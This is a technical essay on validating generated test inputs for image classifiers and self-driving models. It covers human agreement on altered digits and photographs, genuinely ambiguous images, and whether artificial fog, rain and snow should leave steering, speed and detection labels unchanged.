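Riccio and Tonella discarded 27 of DLFuzz's 100 house-number images because one judge named a digit and the other said there was none. Both judges called 70 of the remaining 73 valid, and 35 of those 70 had kept their label.

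The share over all 100 images would be 35 percent if none of those 27 had kept its label, and 62 percent if all of them had. The upper figure is unlikely, since one judge in each pair saw no digit. But the range could be wider, because the study defines agreement by whether the judges considered an image valid and doesn't explain how it counted an image that one judge read as a 5 and the other as a 6.

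The same calculation gives 41 to 73 percent for DeepXplore and 28 to 53 percent for Feature Perturbations. These ranges overlap with each other and with DLFuzz's, so the order of the three is uncertain. Sinvad could reach at most 32 percent and DeepJanus 28 percent, so both rank below DeepXplore and DLFuzz however the discarded images are counted. On photographs, the judges agreed about only 10 of Sinvad's 20 images. Its published rate of 83 percent comes from five of six images, and the share over all 20 could be from 25 to 75 percent.

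Such splits lower the validity rate in the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues. Under that method, the validity rate of DLFuzz's house-number images would fall from 96 to 70 percent with the same answers, so readers can't compare validity rates between the two studies.

Neither discarding the images on which two judges disagree nor counting them as invalid recovers the share of people who would accept an image. Suppose 70 percent of people can name a digit in each of 100 doubtful images. On average, two judges will both accept 49 of them, both reject 9, and disagree on 42. If the tester discards the disagreements, 49 of the remaining 58 images are valid, or 84 percent. If disagreements count as invalid, the figure is 49 percent. Averaging all the answers would give the true 70 percent.

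### Images with no single right answer

More judges will settle some disagreements but not all of them, because an image can really show two things. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an image x truly ambiguous if

P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c

where P(c | x) is the probability that c is the correct class. An invalid image has no correct class, and a mislabelled one has a label whose probability is zero. The definition concerns the image and not the model. A classifier can hesitate over a perfectly clear digit, and often does: Weiss and colleagues looked through the 300 standard test digits on which a classifier was least certain and found only 18 that seemed ambiguous to them.

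Their tool, AmbiGuess, makes such images on purpose. It trains a network to compress images of two classes, such as 4 and 9, into codes and redraw them, forcing the codes for each class into a separate cluster. It then draws images from codes between the clusters. Another part of the network estimates the probability of each class, and the tool keeps an image for testing only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25.

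Weiss and colleagues trained classifiers of four designs on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits. When only one class counted as correct, the classifiers averaged 97 percent accuracy on ordinary test digits and 53 percent on ambiguous ones. For 95 percent of the ambiguous digits, though, their two highest-ranked classes were the two that AmbiGuess had blended to make the digit. A tester who accepted only one label would report 47 failures per 100 ambiguous digits, of which at most about 5 would be answers outside the blended pair.

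Ambiguous images can still expose errors, because a model that returns 2 for something between a 4 and a 9 is wrong on either reading. Classifiers trained only on ordinary digits scored 42 percent on the ambiguous images. Choosing at random between the two blended classes would give about 50 percent, so these classifiers probably returned a third class for at least a sixth of the images. These figures rely on probabilities estimated by a network, though. The team checked the images with classifiers and by looking at samples, but did not ask a panel of people how they read them.

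CIFAR-10H has about 51 human answers per photograph and records how many people chose each label, such as cat or dog. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that more than 80 percent of the photographs score below 0.1 on a measure that is near zero when people's answers match the official label. But the paper also found that the more accurate a classifier was, the more uncertain people tended to be about the photographs it got wrong. Disputed photographs will therefore be more common among a good model's reported failures than in the whole dataset.

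The spread of answers is also useful for training. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of classifier on the full spread and on single labels. Training on the spread raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent on other CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4 to 51.4 percent on a set of less similar pictures. These gains suggest that the disagreements were not all careless clicks.

Testers can base a better rule on the spread of people's answers than on a single expected label. Suppose 50 people look at an altered 4, and 29 answer "4", 20 answer "9" and one answers "not a digit". If only two of them were asked, both would say 4 about a third of the time, both would say 9 about a sixth of the time, and they would split between 4 and 9 nearly half the time. The verdict on a classifier that returns 9 would depend on which two were asked. A tester with all 50 answers can accept any class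 that at least, say, a fifth of people chose, so 4 and 9 pass and 7 fails.

The cut-off is a judgment, but it has to be above zero. A literal reading of the definition by Weiss and colleagues would suggest zero, and then one misclick among 51 people would make a clear picture count as ambiguous. The cut-off should be well above the rate of misclicks, which can be estimated from answers to unaltered images.

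### Crowd workers or experts

Riccio and Tonella's definition of validity refers to "human domain experts", but their judges were crowd workers. They argue that crowdsourcing gave them a large, diverse pool of people with no connection to the research. The difference hardly matters for digits and pizzas, since almost any adult is an expert at recognizing them.

Weiss and colleagues instead take a perfectly trained expert as the standard. They accept that this expert and an ordinary person will be unsure about the same images in simple tasks, but will differ in medicine. A layperson who can't find a tumour in an ultrasound picture may not know what tumours look like, whereas an expert's doubt suggests that the picture lacks the necessary information. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* similarly relies on practitioners to check test images against the requirements of the field.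 The company behind the power-grid pictures needed its own experts for the same reason.

Expertise doesn't help when the classes overlap. Dunn and colleagues used pairs of ImageNet classes such as palace and castle, coffee mug and cup, and screen and monitor. Two architects might disagree about whether an unaltered photograph shows a palace or a castle. Unless people also label the unaltered seeds, a tester could wrongly attribute this disagreement to the generator.

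Critics of crowd work also worry about carelessness. If the only check is one easy question with eleven options, about one in eleven people who click at random will pass. Peterson and colleagues asked each person about ten easy questions, one after every 20 pictures, and required 75 percent correct. Almost nobody could pass by guessing, and they excluded only 14 of their 2,571 participants. Such checks can't catch someone who answers carefully on easy pictures but hurries through hard ones, which is a reason to collect more answers for each image.

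Crowd workers are the better choice for judging images of everyday objects, but for cracks in insulators or medical scans, the tester needs specialists from outside the team. The people who built the generator sometimes judge the images themselves, as with DeepTest's false alarms, but they are a poor substitute for either group because they already know what each image is supposed to show.

### A sound protocol and its price

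A tester could start by mixing 200 randomly chosen reported failures with 100 unaltered images from all the classes. A sample of 200 is enough to estimate the share of reported failures that are real to within about 7 percentage points, and the unaltered images show how often people mislabel images that haven't been changed. No rater should see two versions of the same seed, or know which generator made an image or what the model returned.

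People would first choose from the full list of classes, with extra options for "more than one of these" and "none of these". For ImageNet, they could type a name instead, and someone who hadn't seen the model's output would match it to a class. They would see the seed's label and the model's output only after answering, in random order, and would mark each as acceptable or not. This last step catches false alarms in which both labels are acceptable.

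Ten answers for each of the 300 images makes 3,000 answers. At 7 seconds each, about the time people spent on Sinvad's images, that is just under six hours of work. At $15 an hour, it would cost about $90, plus the platform's fee and a few easy check questions. At the rate Peterson and colleagues paid, $1.50 for 200 pictures, it would cost $22.50, but that rate works out to only $6 an hour.

Stopping after the first three people agree can make an image look clearer than it is. If 70 percent of people read an image as a 5, the first three will all do so about a third of the time. Stopping early would save the tester money, but at these prices the saving isn't worth it. Ten more answers for each of DLFuzz's 27 discarded house numbers would have taken about half an hour in total.

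Published estimates of human effort can be too low. Hu and colleagues estimate that 5,000 answers take 1,000 seconds, but they count only the 0.2 seconds for which each picture was visible. At the pace of the CIFAR-10H participants, 5,000 answers would take more than six hours. That is still far less than the 600,000 seconds (about 167 hours) that Hu and colleagues estimate for labelling a training set.

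Specialists cost more. If three of them each spent 30 seconds per image on the 300 images, at $100 an hour, they would cost $750 in total. Three answers per image are too few to measure the spread of opinion well, so the specialists should each answer alone and then discuss the images they disagree on. The tester should publish the individual answers along with the final verdicts, so others can apply a different rule for disagreements without paying for the work again.

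## Whether fog, rain and snow change the right driving decision

Whether a driving image keeps its label when fog is added depends on which output the tester checks. People may agree that a foggy photograph still shows a road bending left, so it seems safe to expect the original steering angle. But drivers also slow down in fog and miss things they would have seen in sunshine, so the original speed may no longer be correct.

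Zhang and colleagues, who built DeepRoad, hold that the road is the same in any weather, so a model should steer the same way. DeepTest makes this assumption for fog and rain. Baresi and colleagues left snow and rain out of their driving tests because a slippery road may call for a different steering angle. In *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) want steering to stay consistent when the weather changes, but they also give the example of a rule that the car must slow down when visibility drops.

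Bad weather causes real failures. Tian and colleagues list a self-driving car that crashed in the rain in December 2014 while testing for a Hyundai competition. Its sensors had missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians.

### Steering, speed, braking and detection

On a straight road, the wheels should point straight ahead in any weather. On a bend, the right steering angle depends mostly on the shape of the road, unless the tyres are close to losing their grip. A car that takes a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 50 km/h needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r = 13.9²/100 ≈ 1.9 m/s². Dry asphalt allows several times as much, but packed snow may allow only about 2 m/s². On such snow, the driver should slow down before the bend, and at the lower speed the steering angle for dry asphalt is still roughly right. Snow can also hide the lane markings and leave only wheel tracks to follow,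 which may not run along the lane centre.

Speed is different. Suppose a car must be able to stop within the distance its driver can see. With a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is

s = v + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed in metres per second and a is the braking deceleration. If the driver can see 60 metres ahead and the brakes manage 6 m/s², the highest safe speed is 77 km/h. On snow, where they might manage 2 m/s², it is 49 km/h. A model that keeps driving at 77 km/h after the tester adds snow would satisfy an invariance relation and be unable to stop in time.

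The right moment to brake changes as well. From 50 km/h, the same car needs 30 metres to stop on the dry road and 62 metres on snow. If a pedestrian is standing 45 metres ahead, a driver on the dry road can still wait a moment before braking, but a driver on snow should already have braked.

| Output | Should it stay the same? | A reasonable test |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | Roughly, if the road is visible and the speed suits the grip | Same angle, within a tolerance |
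| Speed | No, if visibility or grip drops much | Speed must not rise |
| Braking | No, because stopping distances grow | Braking for the same obstacle must not start later |
| Objects detected | Yes, for objects that are still visible | Same list, without the hidden objects |

For detection, *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) states that adding fog should not affect the entities identified in an image. This is right for thin fog, since a pedestrian in the street is still there, but thick fog may hide the pedestrian completely.

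### How fog hides distant objects

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added artificial fog to Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs. They called the result Foggy Cityscapes and used the standard formula for daytime fog:

I(x) = R(x) · t(x) + L · (1 − t(x))

t(x) = exp(−β · ℓ(x))

R(x) is the colour of pixel x in clear air, I(x) is its colour in the foggy picture, and L is the colour of the fog. ℓ(x) is the distance from the camera, and t(x) is the share of the scene's light that gets through the fog. A larger β means thicker fog.

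If a pedestrian and the wall behind them are about equally far away, the fog adds the same amount of light to both. The difference in brightness between them shrinks to t times what it was, so t is also the share of contrast that remains. With β = 0.03 per metre, an object 60 metres away keeps about 17 percent of its contrast, since exp(−0.03 × 60) ≈ 0.17.

Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5 percent, or 2.996/β. For β = 0.03, it is 100 metres. Fog is defined as visibility below one kilometre, and in the thinnest fog the object at 60 metres would keep 84 percent of its contrast. A report that a model failed in fog therefore means little unless it gives the visibility.

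The formula needs a distance for every pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues estimated distances by comparing pictures from two cameras side by side. These estimates had large holes, so their program divided each photograph into small patches, treated each patch as a flat surface, and gave patches without good data the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. If a distant pedestrian is given the distance of a parked car closer to the camera, the pedestrian will look much too clear in the fog.

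A simpler filter blends the whole picture with grey by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues object that DeepTest's fog looks like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, although real fog hides distant things more than near ones. This table compares the contrast left by the formula with that left by a uniform filter set to 50 percent:

| Distance | Fog with β = 0.03 | Uniform filter |
|---|---|---|
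| 5 m | 86% | 50% |
| 15 m | 64% | 50% |
| 60 m | 17% | 50% |
| 100 m | 5% | 50% |

The uniform filter obscures the road just ahead too much and a distant pedestrian too little. A steering model that aims for a point 15 metres ahead would have a clearer view in the real fog, so the filter may cause a failure that the real fog would not. A pedestrian detector may pass a test that is much easier than detecting pedestrians on a foggy road.

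*Putting Image Manipulations in Context* also uses distances from a pair of cameras, here to add haze to pictures for testing person detectors. Some changes that people could barely see made the detectors' performance drop catastrophically. The label is hardly in doubt in those cases, so these are true failures. Baresi and colleagues mention a method by Pan, Ao and Fan (2021) that generates fog of controllable intensity and direction for driving images, so a tester can raise the fog level step by step.

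Someone has to decide how severe the weather in a test should get. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) looks for the point at which worsening weather pushes object detection below the required level of safety, and notes that the field has no standard way to find it. A developer can use that point to decide when the car should not drive itself. It doesn't show when the labels stop being correct, though, because a detector may fail long before the object becomes invisible to people.

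### When "pedestrian present" stops being a fair label

Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 60 levels darker than the wall behind it, on a scale from 0 to 255. With β = 0.03, the difference falls to about 10 levels at 60 metres, 3 at 100 metres and less than 1 at 150 metres. This treats pixel values as proportional to light, which is only roughly true. After rounding, the pedestrian at 150 metres may have vanished from the file. If so, the image contains no evidence for a detector to use, and a test that requires a detection there produces a false alarm.

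No formula gives the exact distance at which the label stops being valid. The 5 percent in the definition of visibility is a convention, and a large white van will remain recognisable at a greater distance than a child in a grey coat. Human experiments like those Hu and colleagues ran for frost and blur would suit this question well, with participants judging "pedestrian or no pedestrian" instead of "car or not car".

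Artificial fog can also leave distant objects easier to detect than real fog does. A camera adds a little random noise to every picture. Real fog weakens a pedestrian's contrast with the background but not this noise. Adding fog to a finished photograph weakens both, so a difference of 3 brightness levels may be detectable in the artificial picture but lost in a real one.

Foggy Cityscapes keeps the labels of the clear photographs, including detailed per-pixel labels for 550 images. Woodlief and colleagues cite more than 90 minutes of work per image for labels of this quality, so labelling the 550 images afresh would have taken over 800 hours. Training on these images improved results on 101 real foggy photographs that Sakaridis and colleagues had labelled separately, so most of the inherited labels must have been useful. But a distant pedestrian covers very few pixels, so a network can improve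 a good deal even if the labels for such pedestrians are wrong.

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, each with a picture of the same scene in normal conditions. A mask marks the regions where the content is uncertain. A tester can expect the right answer in the clear regions and judge the uncertain ones separately, instead of accepting or rejecting the whole picture.

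A tester who adds artificial fog to an image could change its labels too, as Woodlief and colleagues do for other alterations. Their program can paste in a car or a pedestrian and add it to the label, or repaint a car and leave the label unchanged. For fog, a program could compute t for each labelled object and no longer require the detector to find objects whose contrast has fallen below a limit measured in tests with people.

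A test image can be correctly labeled and still be unfair because it shows a scene that couldn't exist. In 150,000 altered images, Woodlief and colleagues found 1,210 cases in which one of five systems got at least one percentage point more of the picture wrong than before. The three researchers inspected every case where accuracy dropped by five points or more and a tenth of the rest, and called a case false if any of them found the picture impossible in the real world. For the system with the most cases, 43 percent of the smallest drops and 53 percent of the largest were false. In one false case, the program had pasted a car on top of someone walking a dog. Adding artificial weather can also make a picture unrealistic.

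### DeepRoad's snow and rain

DeepRoad uses a generative network called UNIT to add snow and rain to driving images. Zhang and colleagues trained it on sunny frames from the Udacity recordings and on 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and heavy rain from YouTube. The training doesn't require photos of the same road in different weather. One half of the network turns a sunny frame into a compact code that should describe the scene without its weather, and the other half generates a snowy frame from that code. During training, a frame converted from sunny to snowy and back should match the original.

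This keeps most of the scene in place, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that cars or trees may go missing. A missing tree hardly affects the steering, but a missing car could change it. They didn't test speed, only steering, for which invariance is easiest to defend.

DeepRoad compares the model's steering angle on the transformed frame with its angle on the original and counts a failure if they differ by more than a fixed number of degrees. This check needs no human labels, but it misses a mistake that the model makes in both kinds of weather.

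| Weather | Model | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

These are probably degrees at the steering wheel, because front wheels that turn at most 25 degrees to either side could hardly be off by more than 40 degrees in 10,000 frames of motorway driving. At a steering ratio of 15 to 1, a 10-degree error at the steering wheel is about 0.7 degrees at the front wheels.

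Chauffeur's failure count in snow varies more than sevenfold with the choice of limit, as DeepTest's results would suggest. But Rwightman has the fewest failures at every limit in both kinds of weather, so the ranking depends less on the limit than the totals do.

Autumn's results in rain look odd because the count is the same at every limit, which means each of the 5,279 outputs was off by more than 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is that the generator, UNIT, draws each frame separately, so streaks and textures may jump from one frame to the next, and Autumn steers by the apparent motion between frames. Real rain wouldn't make the whole road flicker, so if the flicker caused Autumn's errors, many of these failures come from the test.

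DeepRoad also includes an input check meant to run in the car. It extracts features from a camera frame with a trained network, reduces them to a few numbers and measures how far these are from those of the training images. With a threshold of 2.5, the check rejected all the real rainy frames, 85 percent of the real snowy ones and 21 percent of the sunny ones.

The check measures how familiar a frame is, which has little to do with whether its label is still correct. Using it to filter test images would discard nearly all of the bad-weather images. It does suggest that a driving model in a snowstorm could also be right to ask the driver to take over. If the car does this in time, the model's steering error won't affect the car's path.

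### Driving through generated weather

Baresi and colleagues test the model while it drives in the Udacity simulator. A generative network changes the scenery in each frame, the model steers using the changed frame, and the simulator moves the car and draws the next frame. The test fails if the car leaves its lane or hits something, so, as in NVIDIA's simulator, the tester doesn't need a correct steering angle for each frame.

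The simulator's road stays dry, however, so if the network added snow to the images, the tyres would grip as well as before, and a model might pass a snow test that it would fail on real snow. This is a stronger reason to exclude snow and rain than the steering angle is. The exclusion isn't entirely consistent, since "winter" stayed on the list of 52 conditions. Fog is also on the list, but the final driving tests used nine other conditions, including night and a dust storm.

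Image generators of this type take about one to two seconds per image and may draw each frame quite differently. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network to imitate them. It takes 12 milliseconds per frame and gives more consistent results, which reduces the flicker that may have affected Autumn.

In the human study, the automated check on the road's shape wrongly passed 13 percent of the image pairs in which people saw a different road. These errors made up 3 percent of all the pairs.

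Four steering models failed 600 times across 108 simulations, which used pictures from three editing methods. The method that edits the whole image according to a written instruction caused 411 of the failures, but people found its pictures the least realistic, and the road check had rejected 48 percent of them. Another method, which repaints only the surroundings and leaves the road untouched, caused 97 failures. These are more convincing evidence against the models, because the check had rejected fewer than 1 percent of that method's pictures.

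In a second simulator, CARLA, a more complete driving system ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles in the altered scenery, and did neither in the original. The check in CARLA also covered pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights. A car should stop at a visible red light in any weather, so there is little doubt about the correct label for these failures.

### Whether a steering error leads out of the lane

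Most of the error counts for fog, rain and snow come from tests on single images, where a model's error doesn't affect what it sees next. On the road, the next frame shows the result of the last decision, so the model can correct an error.

The car in the pure-pursuit example has a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and is travelling at 72 km/h towards a target 15 metres ahead. If the steering wheel is off by 40 degrees for a single frame, a twentieth of a second, the car turns by about 1 degree, and the steering in the following frames can correct this. If the steering wheel is always off by 10 degrees, the car settles about half a metre to one side, where the error and the correction cancel out, and probably stays in its lane. A constant error of 40 degrees would put it almost 2 metres to the side and out of the lane. DeepRoad's count is the same whether a 40-degree error occurs for one frame on each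 of 100 separate stretches of road or lasts for 100 frames in a row.

*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* provides some evidence on whether such deviations predict crashes. Its method uses an image generator to alter frames from simulator recordings that include crashes, and raises an alarm if the model's output, averaged over several frames, changes too much. With added snow, the alarms predicted 141 of 196 crashes. Another 72 alarms, about a third of the total, were not followed by a crash.

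Adding snow was hardly better at predicting crashes than slightly changing the background, which predicted 137 crashes with 77 false alarms. The alarms seem to reflect the model's uncertainty about the scene, whichever change is made. They predict crashes in the original recordings, so they can't show whether the car would have crashed in the snow.

The paper reports that 66 percent of the snow alarms were right, compared with 37 percent for an older method that flags unfamiliar frames. But the snow relation was tested on only 480 crash-free cases, and the older method on 3,142. The snow relation raised a false alarm in 15 percent of its crash-free cases. At that rate, it would have raised about 470 false alarms in the larger set, and only 23 percent of its alarms would have been right.

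Unsteady steering is also a poor guide to how often a model fails. In the least familiar scenery that instruction editing produced, the Epoch model failed 80 times while steering much more smoothly than usual, whereas a model based on a vision transformer failed 24 times while steering far more abruptly than usual. Epoch may have steered smoothly because it reacted too little to the road.

A tester with a simulator should therefore record where the car leaves its lane as well as how often. Baresi and colleagues divide the track into 40 sectors and report the share with a failure, which shows whether a model fails all around the track or only at one bend. A tester who has only recorded images can count each unbroken run of large errors as one failure and report how long it lasted.
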